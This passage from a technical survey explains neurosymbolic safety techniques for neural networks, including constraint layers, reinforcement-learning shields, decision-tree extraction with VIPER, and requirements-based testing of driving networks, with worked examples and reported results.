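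Suppose a network gives "accelerate" a probability of 0.9, "brake" 0.1 and "red light" 0.8, and the rule is to brake at red lights. The probability of a violation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the rule holds with probability 0.28 and the semantic loss is −ln 0.28 ≈ 1.27. Training lowers the loss on the training images, but the network can still break the rule on a new image.

A constraint layer rules out violations by changing the output itself. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the network's last layer with one that computes:

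p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

For an input x, q is the network's probability for a combination of labels y, and c is 1 if the combination obeys the rule and 0 if it does not. Z is the sum of q × c over all combinations, and dividing each q × c by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Compiled circuits make this sum practical to compute.

In the experiments, networks had to find the shortest path through a small grid, complete a person's ranking of sushi types, and find the cheapest route across a map from the game *Warcraft II*. An output was consistent if it was a valid path or ranking, and exact if it matched the correct answer.

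| Task | No rule: consistent | Semantic loss: consistent | Layer: consistent | Semantic loss: exact | Layer: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | 7.0% | 75.2% | 100% | 28.5% | 37.6% |
| Sushi ranking | 2.7% | 69.8% | 100% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Warcraft route | 56.9% | 61.2% | 100% | 59.4% | 78.2% |

The layer was better on both measures, but a consistent output can still be wrong. In the grid task, every output was a valid path, but only 37.6% were correct.

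In a driving system, the layer could satisfy the rule in a dangerous way. In the red-light example, three combinations remain after the layer removes "accelerate" with "red light". Their new probabilities are 0.18/0.28 = 0.64 for accelerating with no red light, 0.29 for braking at a red light, and 0.07 for braking with no red light. The most probable output is now "accelerate, no red light", which satisfies the rule by dropping the red light, although the network had assigned it a probability of 80%. Engineers can prevent this by treating the detected light as a fixed input and letting the rule change only the action.

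Another constraint layer, CCN+, corrects the outputs one at a time in a fixed order. According to *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026), the layer turns each rule into an if-then statement about whichever of the rule's outputs comes last in that order, so changing the order changes the layer. Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues tested the layer on 19 datasets in *CCN+*.

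The order of the labels can matter for safety. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) includes the rule that every traffic light is red, yellow or green. If a network detects a traffic light but no colour, the layer assigns the colour that comes last in the order, so the order can determine whether the light is labelled green or red.

The PiShield software package adds such layers to any network, during or after training. It enforced 243 written requirements on ROAD-R, the source of the dashcam images in the driving-rule experiment. Training with the layer also raised average precision from 0.288 to 0.303.

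### When the model or the sensors are wrong

A shield's guarantee holds only if the model of the environment is right. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for this model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the state of the environment.

The game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, since no controller could prepare for everything. All such behaviour leads to a single state in which the shield allows every action. In their water tank example, if a faulty pipe let in 5 litres per second, the shield would stop restricting the valve as soon as it detected a rise that the model treats as impossible. REVEL has a similar weakness, because Anderson and colleagues built its worst-case models by hand and kept them fixed during training.

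The shield also needs the current state as input. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield in Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A real vehicle has no simulator to supply these values, so its shield would need a perception network, which may have learned reasoning shortcuts.

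### Probabilistic logic shields

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, tried to make shields cope with uncertain sensors. Sensor networks supply probabilities such as "there is a ghost on the left, 0.8", and a program in ProbLog, the language behind DeepProbLog, calculates how likely each action is to be safe. The shield then adjusts the policy π:

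π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

The denominator is the average safety of the original policy, so actions that are safer than average become more likely and the others less likely.

One of their example programs is small enough to work through by hand. An agent does nothing with probability 0.2, goes left with 0.6 and goes right with 0.2. There is a ghost on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with 0.1. Moving towards a ghost causes a crash.

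| Action | Original probability | Probability of being safe | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Left | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.5, the probability that the original policy is safe. The shielded policy is safe with probability 0.4 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.772. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original when safety is calculated with the program.

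The agent still goes left about a quarter of the time. A shield that rounds the sensor values to 0 or 1 and rejects unsafe actions would block that move, and the agent would be safe with probability 0.95. The probabilistic shield works better when the probability of a danger is below the rounding threshold. If the ghost on the left had a probability of 0.4, the rounding shield would treat it as absent.

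The larger benefit may come from training, which can work back through the calculation to adjust the network, as in DeepProbLog. Yang and colleagues also add the semantic loss as a penalty for unsafe policies. A policy that learns to avoid the ghost needs less correction from the shield.

They tested the method on two versions each of a star-collecting game, a Pacman game and a car race. They scored violations from 0 to 1, and the averages over the six tasks work out as follows:

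| | Perfect sensors | Noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting shield | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Probabilistic shield | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Without a shield, the average was 0.78, so the probabilistic shield reduced violations but left many, especially in Pacman. The results provide little evidence about noise, since the gap between the two shields was about the same with perfect sensors. The noisy sensors were more than 99% accurate, so they were a mild test.

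The car race shows how an incomplete safety program can do harm. The sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's speed. Even with perfect sensors, the rejecting shield led to more violations than no shield.

Looking more steps ahead reduces violations, but soon takes too much computation. In Pacman, going from one step to three lowered the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57, while the compiled circuit grew from 116 to 8,246 nodes. With four steps, it had 373,676 nodes and took 27 seconds to evaluate. A follow-up, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), adds that the future transitions may also be cumbersome to write down. The method handles only discrete actions, so the car race offered five fixed commands instead of continuous steering. It also relies on the sensors' probabilities, so the shield hardly reacts to a real ghost if a network gives it a probability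 of 0.01.

### Learned models, robots and the cost in performance

Several recent methods learn the missing model from experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as the agent learns more about its environment. In most environments, this shield allowed about as many violations as one built from the true model. Rewards sometimes dropped after an update until the agent adapted to the new shield.

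*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a shield that needs no model of the environment. The shield uses a network's estimates of future safety costs to keep the expected cost within a budget. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the water tank, because single runs can exceed the budget and the bound depends on the accuracy of the network's estimates.

Safety can also cost a lot of performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) tests a shield that hands control to a backup controller when the learned policy might become unsafe. On a harder version of a pole-balancing task, the results were:

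| Method | Reward | Probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| New shield | 30.7 | 1.000 |
| Older shield, MPS | 43.2 | 1.000 |
| Older shield, DMPS | 65.1 | 1.000 |
| CPO, no shield | 152.0 | 0.980 |
| PPO with a safety penalty, no shield | 171.0 | 0.811 |

In theory, the new shield guarantees a 0.98 probability of safety. CPO reached that level in the test and earned five times the reward, but it has no guarantee. On the standard version of the task, all three shields and CPO were perfectly safe and earned the full reward of 200. In a test with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield kept the robot safe but intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled it.

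*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports fewer safety violations, competitive rewards and only a modest increase in running time, even when physical properties of the environment changed.

Some shields now protect much larger networks. *CarryOn* (2026) applies one to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. The shield checks distances to obstacles instead of logical formulas. On LIBERO-Safety, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, it reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 71.1% to 22.7% for one model. With training on safe demonstrations alone, 52.6% of episodes still had violations.

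The shield's check took 21 milliseconds per call, compared with 48 for the robot's model and 171 for the perception that supplies the obstacle positions. The robot completed its task without a violation in 14.6% of episodes, up from 6.7%. These figures come from simulation, but CarryOn also includes trials on a physical robot that moves a carrot past an obstacle.

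## A decision tree copied from a neural policy

A shield leaves an unverified network in control and corrects some of its actions. Engineers can instead train a network, copy its behaviour into a decision tree, and let the tree control the system. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about the input, such as "is the ball's speed above 2?", and each answer leads to another question or to an action. Each path to an action covers a box-shaped region of inputs, which makes trees much easier to verify than networks.

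*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, a method for copying a neural policy into a decision tree. VIPER starts from a network because trees are hard to train by trial and error. On cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright, an existing method for training trees directly scored only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 runs.

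### How VIPER builds the tree

The simplest way to copy a network is to record what it does in each state it visits and train a tree on the record. But the tree will make some mistakes, and a mistake can lead to a state that the network never visited, where the tree has no examples to go by. An older algorithm, DAGGER, collects examples while the tree is in control. VIPER extends DAGGER and repeats these steps:

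1. The current tree controls the system. In the first round, the network does.
2. The network labels every state reached with the action it would have taken there.
3. The new examples join those from earlier rounds.
4. VIPER draws a training set from the whole collection, choosing states more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
5. A standard algorithm fits a new tree to this training set.

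After the last round, VIPER keeps the best of the trees. Step 4 is the main addition to DAGGER. It uses Q(s, a), the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the network, and V(s), the total if the network chooses this action too. The weight of a state is:

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

For example, suppose a car can either drive on or brake:

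| State | Q(drive on) | Q(brake) | V | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 100 | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| Pedestrian ahead | 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

If the collection contains 990 states with an empty road and 10 with a pedestrian, each group has a total weight of 990, so each makes up about half of the new training set. A tree that always drives on would match the network in 99% of the original states but only about half of the new training set. The learning algorithm is therefore much more likely to add a question about pedestrians.

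When a network outputs action probabilities instead of Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability as Q. If the network gives two actions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the weight is ln 0.99 − ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the weight is about 0.4. This assumes that the choice matters more when the network is more confident, which is not always true.

The weighting made the trees much smaller. To reach the perfect score of 21 in the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions together), while DAGGER needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459.

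### What the solvers proved and refuted

Bastani and colleagues checked a different property in each task:

| Task | Source of the tree | Nodes | Score | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | Network | 769 | 21 of 21 | Local robustness at five states | Exact limits found |
| Toy Pong | Network | 31 | 250 of 250 | Never misses the ball | Refuted, then proved after a repair |
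| Cart-pole, moving right | Network | 3 | 200 of 200 | Pole stays up for ten steps | Proved |
| Cart-pole, balancing | Network | Not given | 200 of 200 | Settles in the upright position | Does not hold |
| Cart-pole, balancing | Classical controller | 3 | 200 of 200 | Settles in the upright position | Proved near upright |

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" had no model of how Atari Pong works, so it could not prove that the tree always wins. It instead calculated how far the inputs can change before the tree chooses a different action, which took under three seconds per state. For a comparable network, the solver Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and ran out of time after an hour on a fifth. Network verifiers have become much faster since 2018, so the speed advantage of trees is probably smaller now.

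In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit up or down per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half must return there within 40 steps if the paddle hits it. A proof for 40 steps is therefore enough for a game of any length, because the same argument applies after each return. The tree had played perfectly in test games, but when the solver Z3 searched for a game in which the ball does not come back, it found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

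Bastani and colleagues used the counterexample to find two repairs. They traced the miss to a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and added a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer one. The other repair was to make the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The cart-pole results are weaker. The safety proof covers only the first ten time steps and replaces the real physics with a linear approximation. The stability property failed because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, so neither the network nor its tree learned to bring it to rest upright. Bastani and colleagues then copied a tree from a classical controller designed for stability, and proved that this tree brings the pole to rest from any state within 0.03 of the upright position in every variable. That proof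 also approximates the physics, though more accurately, and this second tree was not copied from a neural network.

### Why a proof about the tree does not cover the network

A proof about the tree applies to the deployed system only if the tree replaces the network. In toy Pong, Z3 found a fault in the tree that the original network did not have, and repairing the tree did not change the network. Bastani and colleagues say they could not tell whether the network had other faults.

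A proof about the tree may not hold for the network, even if the two almost always agree. Suppose a verifier proves that a tree brakes for every pedestrian, and the tree agrees with the car's network in 99% of 1,000 sampled states. If the ten disagreements are the only ten states with a pedestrian, the network failed to brake in all of them. Even perfect agreement in 1,000 independent samples would show only, with 95% confidence, that the two disagree in less than about 0.3% of states sampled the same way. A safety proof has to cover every state, including rare ones. A single different action can also take the network into situations missing from the sample.

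Fidelity can also be a misleading measure of performance, as Bastani and colleagues show with the example of a corridor. An agent starts in the middle, 99 steps from each end. A door one step before the left end leads to a prize of 300 points, and the right end has a prize of 299.5. The network goes left and takes the door. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network in 99 of the 100 states it visits but misses the door and earns nothing, while one that always goes right agrees in only one state and earns 299.5.

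To prove that the tree and the network choose the same action in every state, a verifier would have to analyse the network, which is the work the tree was meant to avoid.

Replacing the network with a tree has its own drawbacks. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189. The Pong tree also needs the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, whereas the original network played from the screen image. In a real system, such a tree would depend on a perception network, as a shield does.

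### From TREPAN to rules for image classifiers

The idea of copying a network into a tree is much older than VIPER. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) described TREPAN, which does this for classifiers. Ordinary tree learning runs short of data because each question splits the examples into smaller groups. TREPAN generates new inputs that fit the current branch and labels them with the network, so it can base every question on at least 1,000 examples. It extends the branch where the tree's answers are likely to differ from the network's on the most inputs.

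On four datasets, TREPAN's trees had at most 15 questions and agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of examples. They were 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks, but more accurate than trees trained directly on the data. TREPAN counts every disagreement equally, which is reasonable for separate classifications but less reasonable for a controller, where one wrong action can end the game.

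Other researchers extracted programs instead of trees. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Verma and colleagues searched in 2018 for a program that imitates a trained network. In 2019, they alternated between improving a neural policy and turning it back into a program, much as REVEL later did with its shields.

For image classifiers, the inputs are pixels, so a readable rule first needs suitable concepts. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, take them from the filters in the last convolutional layer of a network, each of which responds to certain visual patterns. The method has four steps:

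1. Measure how strongly each filter responds to each training image.
2. Turn each response into "on" or "off", using a threshold based on the filter's average response and how much it varies.
3. Learn rules with exceptions from the resulting table, such as "class 2 if filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off, unless exception 1 applies".
4. Name each filter by comparing the image areas it responds to with objects that people have outlined. The rule might then read "bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed".

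The rules replace all the layers after the filters, so they determine the new system's answer and also explain it. Padalkar and colleagues count the conditions in the rules as a measure of size. The last column gives the size after they retrained the network so that fewer filters respond to each class:

| Images | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions | Conditions after retraining |
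|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92% | 93% | 28 | 12 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 64% | 67% | 131 | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 42% | 46% | 131 | 65 |
| 43 German traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 | 99 |

With ten kinds of room, the rules disagree with the network on more than half of the images, so they explain the original network poorly. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to the second step, which discards more information as the number of classes grows. Retraining raised fidelity to 85% for the traffic signs and did not lower it in any of these four cases.

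The filters are still neural, and their names are approximate. One filter may respond to both cabinets and doors, and the method can then give it both names. A rule about bathtubs therefore has the same grounding problem as the driving model's rule about red lights. *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) extends the approach to transformers, which have no such filters.

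### Whether people can read trees and rules

One test of readability is whether people can predict what a system will do. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study with 231 online participants. People who saw a policy as a decision tree predicted about one more action correctly than people who read a text description. Yet participants rated one of the two text versions as more useful than the tree, so people's preferences are a poor guide to which explanation they understand. Participants with more computer science experience preferred trees and programs more strongly.

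A tree's size also affects how easily people can understand it. *An Evaluation of the Human Interpretability of Explanation* cites an experiment on predicting house prices, in which people found longer explanations harder to simulate accurately. VIPER's three-node tree for cart-pole has one question and two possible answers, so anyone can follow it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can always list the rules behind a large VIPER tree's decision but cannot do the computation themselves. The second claim seems too strong for Pong, where a decision would take about nine questions if the 769-node tree were balanced. Understanding the whole policy is much harder, since the tree has 385 leaves, each giving an action.

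Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured these two kinds of readability separately. They copied trained networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks, and rewrote them as plain Python. They used the time to compute one action as a proxy measure of the effort of following a decision, and the program's length as a proxy measure of the effort of reading all of it. Trees computed actions faster than networks, but a small network could be shorter than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

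No type of policy was best in every task. A tree gave the best balance of score and readability in Pong, and a small network did in a moon-landing task. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers compared with 20 for Pong. Kohler and colleagues also found that the time to verify a network grew exponentially with its size, so copying a large network into a small one can speed up verification even without a tree. They measured readability with stand-ins for human judgement, which they did not test on people.

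Engineers can often shrink a tree without lowering its score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that removing branches from extracted trees does not immediately lower the score, but that the score drops once the tree becomes too simple. It also uses size as its measure and calls for user studies. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling jobs, limits them to a depth of four because people find large programs hard to understand, even though deeper ones can perform better.

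### Policies written by language models

A language model can write a readable policy without a neural policy to copy. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave a model the format of the game state and the possible actions, and it wrote a controller in Python. After each game, the model used a record of play and the score to revise the program. Nobody has to measure the program's fidelity, because it is itself the controller.

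One early Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, but the paddle often arrived too late, and the program scored −8. In the next version, the language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed the target to the ball's height plus five times its vertical speed, and halved the distance at which the paddle stops adjusting. The score rose to 18 out of 21. This took seven calls to the model. Later revisions were often worse. Across all Atari games played, 72% scored below the best earlier game in the same run, so the system keeps the best program it has found.

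After 20 million steps of training, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, scored higher than the Python programs on three of the six Atari games. The programs scored higher on the other three with far less play. In the game Flappy Bird, the programs worked unchanged with stronger gravity or narrower gaps, and some other changes required only new numbers in the code. They failed when gravity was reversed, because that requires a different program structure.

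For simulated robots, the language model writes formulas for quantities such as body posture, and a random search finds how strongly each one should affect each motor. On half-cheetah, the resulting program scored 3,959, close to the score of VIPER's 9,757-node tree, although the two experiments may have used different versions of the task. On a humanoid robot, the reward included points for staying upright, so the program earned 473 points even though the robot typically ended up 0.44 metres behind its starting point. The cart-pole network similarly never learned to stand still because its reward didn't require it.

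*AutoHarness* (2026) applies a similar method to 16 single-player text games. Programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning on three games, worse on five and equally well on eight. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while testing GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

Like VIPER's trees, these programs take structured data as input instead of images. Their developers relied on testing instead of proofs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) has a language model write policies for groups of agents, and each program has to pass only syntax checks and a short trial run before its evaluation. The revised Pong rule uses only comparisons and linear arithmetic, so a solver could check it in toy Pong the same way as VIPER's tree. General Python code can also contain loops and calls to other functions, which are much harder to verify.

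## Driving tests generated from written requirements

Engineers can also test a network without copying it or proving anything about it. For an ordinary program, testers can take inputs and expected outputs from written requirements, which describe situations and what the program must do in them. Turning those situations into images is hard for a neural network that processes camera images, so early researchers mostly built their tests in other ways.

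### Image changes and neuron coverage

One common approach is to blur, brighten or rotate an existing photograph and check that the network's output stays the same. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepRoad, which uses an image generator to redraw road scenes in different weather and checks whether a driving network behaves consistently. Like proofs of local robustness, these tests check only whether the network is consistent.

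Testers also want to know when they have tested enough. Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. This says little about a neural network, because every image passes through the same lines of code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input / all neurons

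The 10,000 test images of MNIST reached a neuron coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three digit-reading networks. DeepXplore changes images to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. If they disagree about a digit, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the new image. Later measures are finer. For example, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines k-multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach.

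High coverage does not mean that tests are good at finding faults, and its correlation with robustness is limited (*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). Coverage measures which neurons respond, not whether the output is right, and a test set could activate every neuron in a braking network without including a pedestrian. In *Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, Ashmore and Banks (2021) conclude that none of the reasons coverage is useful for ordinary software apply to neural networks. In their view, existing techniques can partly achieve the two aims of requirements-based coverage, which are to show that the software meets its requirements and that the requirements cover its behaviour.

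### The ten-metre rule

Requirements-based testing derives each test from a written requirement. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already have to trace their tests to requirements. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for deriving such tests for image networks. Its main example requires a driving network not to accelerate when another vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres.

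The rule comes from section 46.2-816 of the Virginia traffic code, which forbids drivers to follow another vehicle too closely. The state's driver's manual explains "too closely" using gaps of two, three or four seconds. At 50 km/h, a two-second gap is about 28 metres.

Mozumder and colleagues deliberately made their rule weaker than the law. It applies only at distances that they consider too short under any of the three gaps, and it forbids accelerating but doesn't require braking. A network that breaks the rule should therefore also break the law, so developers can take every violation seriously. This reasoning fails below 18 km/h, where a two-second gap is shorter than 10 metres, so a car that speeds up gently in a traffic jam can break the rule without breaking the law.

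A weak rule also misses many violations. A car driving 15 metres behind another at 100 km/h breaks the law, but the rule doesn't apply to it. A network that always obeys the rule may therefore still not keep a legal distance.

### From the rule to a test

The method, RBT4DNN, turns a rule into tests in five steps:

1. An engineer writes the rule with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "in the same lane". The precondition says when the rule applies, and the postcondition says what the network must then do.
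2. A program labels existing images with the glossary terms.
3. The program selects the images that match the precondition and uses them to fine-tune an image generator.
4. The generator draws new images from the text of the precondition.
5. The network under test processes each image, and a simple check compares its output with the postcondition. Here, the acceleration must be zero or less.

For the driving images, the labels in step 2 come from scene graphs. A scene graph has a node for each object in the scene and a labelled link for each relation between objects. Suppose the graph contains "the test car is in lane 1", "lane 2 is left of lane 1" and "car 17 is in lane 2". The program follows these links from the test car to determine that car 17 is in the lane to the left.

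The generator is Flux, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, it produced plausible roads, but some cars drove in the wrong direction and the camera height varied. Mozumder and colleagues left Flux's parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, a technique called LoRA. They trained a separate set for each requirement because digit images generated with a shared set matched the preconditions less often. Training for driving took about 83 minutes per requirement on one graphics processor.

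Xie and colleagues represented "stop sign" with a network inside the specification. RBT4DNN also uses a trained network to represent the situation, but only to generate examples. Nobody has to translate this network into constraints, so it can be far larger than a specification network. However, RBT4DNN gives engineers test results rather than a proof.

### How many images match the requirement

Mozumder and colleagues tested 23 requirements on four sets of images:

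| Images | Requirements | Example | Network under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 6 | A very thick 7 is still a 7 | Vision transformer, 99.49% accurate |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 6 | Someone with glasses and a hat is wearing glasses | Vision transformer, 90.34% accurate |
| Simulated driving (SGSM) | 7 | The ten-metre rule | Network that outputs steering and acceleration |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 4 | An animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs is a bird | Three classifiers, 85.4–87.1% accurate |

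A test is useful only if its image matches the precondition. Separate classifiers, one trained for each glossary term, checked the generated images for this. Across the 19 requirements in the first three sets, 91.9% of the images matched. For driving, the average was 82.3%, and individual requirements ranged from 65% to 97%.

With a match rate of 82.3%, about 18 of every 100 driving images may not fit the requirement, so a low failure rate is hard to interpret. Suppose 823 of 1,000 images generated for the ten-metre rule show a car within 10 metres, and a network accelerates on 30 of the 1,000. The true failure rate is 3.6% if all 30 are among the 823 matching images, but zero if they are all among the other 177, where accelerating is allowed. Up to 177 of the passes may also come from images that don't test the rule.

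The classifiers also make mistakes, so the 82.3% match rate is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. They confirmed only 94.8% of the real images from the driving dataset that matched according to their labels. If they missed the same share of matching generated images and never accepted a wrong one, the true match rate would be about 87%, but it would be lower if they accepted some wrong images. However, Mozumder and colleagues show four images that the classifiers rejected for the requirement with the lowest match rate, and three of these clearly fit it.

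For faces, the labels were part of the problem. The classifiers confirmed only 54.6% of the real images labelled as showing someone with glasses and wavy hair. Of ten of the rejected images, one showed no glasses and four showed no wavy hair.

### Failures and false alarms

For each requirement, Mozumder and colleagues generated 1,000 images and repeated this ten times. The driving results were:

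| The rule applies when | The network must | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, in the same lane | Not accelerate | Under 90% |
| A red or yellow light controls the lane | Decelerate | Under 90% |
| The light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres in front | Accelerate | 88.7% |
| The car is in the rightmost lane, outside an intersection | Not steer right | 99.7% or more |
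| The car is in the leftmost lane, outside an intersection | Not steer left | 99.7% or more |
| A vehicle is within 7 metres in the lane to the left | Not steer left | 99.7% or more |
| A vehicle is within 7 metres in the lane to the right | Not steer right | 99.7% or more |

Thick 7s were the only digits with a pass rate below 90%, and about 97% of the tests passed for the other digits. For faces, the pass rate was below 90% for people with brown hair or a hat, whether the generator had learned from human labels or a model's labels. With the model's labels, it was also below 90% for people who were bald or had a moustache. These low rates are not surprising, since the network was only about 90% accurate on ordinary faces.

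To find out how many failures were false alarms, several of the researchers looked at 30 randomly chosen failures for each of the ten results below 90%. They judged all 300 images realistic and disagreed about the precondition in 1.7% of cases. They report false positive rates below 11.5%, measured as a share of all tests rather than of failures. For the green-light rule, none of the 30 failures matched the precondition, so its false positive rate of 11.3% equals its whole failure rate. Each of these images showed a vehicle less than 10 metres ahead, so the network was right not to accelerate.

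Mozumder and colleagues suspected that the generator had not learned distances precisely. They removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and fine-tuned the generator again. Only one of 1,000 new tests then failed, and that failure was also a false alarm. They report failures for 17 of 19 requirements, but those for the green-light rule were probably all or nearly all generator errors.

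Most of the failures at red lights did violate the written rule, but the light was often so far away that a driver would not need to brake yet. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a distance limit to the rule, such as 25 metres. Unlike the ten-metre rule, the red-light rule was stricter than good driving requires, so many of its violations result more from the requirement than from a fault in the network.

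The check in step 5 has no tolerance either, so an output barely above zero counts as a violation of the ten-metre rule, even though the network's typical acceleration error was about 0.58 on its own scale (the square root of its mean squared error, 0.331). Reporting the size of each violation would help developers distinguish noise from a car that clearly speeds up.

On the photographs, the three classifiers passed 93.7% to 99.5% of the tests. Some images showed an insect on a flower, such as a moth on a daisy, and all three classifiers tended to name the flower. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developers want. One classifier also mistook insects for ticks, which is a clearer fault because ticks are arachnids.

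Two of the lane rules had no failures in 10,000 tests. If all the test images had matched their preconditions and been independent samples, this would show with 95% confidence that the network fails on fewer than 0.03% of such images. The result applies only to images like those the generator produces, and the generator had learned from 10,885 images of a single town in the driving simulator CARLA. Fine-tuning made its output much more like those images. For the ten-metre rule, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images fell from 0.149 to 0.036, where 0 means no difference. A situation missing from the original images, such as a truck losing its load, will probably be missing from the tests too.

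### Changing features that should not matter

A follow-up method, *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), is meant to reach rarer situations. It starts from images on which the network obeys a rule, changes one feature not mentioned in the rule, such as the colour of the car ahead, and checks whether the network still obeys. An engineer lists these features in a tree, which might divide "vehicle in front" into type and colour, and colour into black, green and blue. The engineer also has to make sure that the features are irrelevant to the rule. If a rule is about stopped school buses, for example, turning the bus into an ordinary car would make the rule inapplicable.

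An image-editing model makes ten versions of each of 100 images. For the versions that fail, a vision-language model describes what has changed, and a program groups similar descriptions. The next round tests the most frequent changes separately.

For the ten-metre rule, the first round replaced the vehicle ahead. In later rounds, changing its colour to blue, green or teal consistently led to failures, although teal was not in the engineer's tree. Among vehicle types, trucks appeared in the most failures. Edits to the background never made the network break this rule. These results are more useful to a developer than a failure rate because they suggest which training images to add.

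The later rounds are important because a feature common among failures may not cause them. If the editing model painted most cars blue, most failures would show blue cars even if colour made no difference. The method also relies on edits leaving the distance unchanged. A truck that replaces a small car may look closer or further away, and the 2025 experiments had already shown that a generator can be poor at controlling distance.

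Mozumder and colleagues also tested a network that finds large rocks in pictures from Mars rovers. General weather changes caused no failures, but the network missed rocks when the researchers added a dust storm, which the original pictures did not contain.

### Monitoring rules with scene graphs

Many traffic rules concern a sequence of events, which one image cannot show. A monitor can check such a rule by turning each moment of a drive into a scene graph and following how the graph changes. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, use rules in SceneFlow, a language for such monitors. SceneFlow first describes single moments. For example, "ego.aheadOf ∩ Bike ≠ ∅" means that the set of objects ahead of the test car, called ego, includes a bicycle. It then connects these statements with temporal logic. Their rule for overtaking a bicycle is:

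(behind bike ∧ safe distance ∧ F(in front of bike)) → X(safe distance U in front of bike)

In the formula, F means "eventually", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". If the car starts behind a bicycle at a safe distance and later gets in front of it, the car must keep a safe distance until it is in front. As in the water-tank shield, a program turns the formula into an automaton, which here reads one scene graph at a time. SceneFlow can express 110 of the 114 rules that apply to a driving system in the Virginia code's chapter on traffic.

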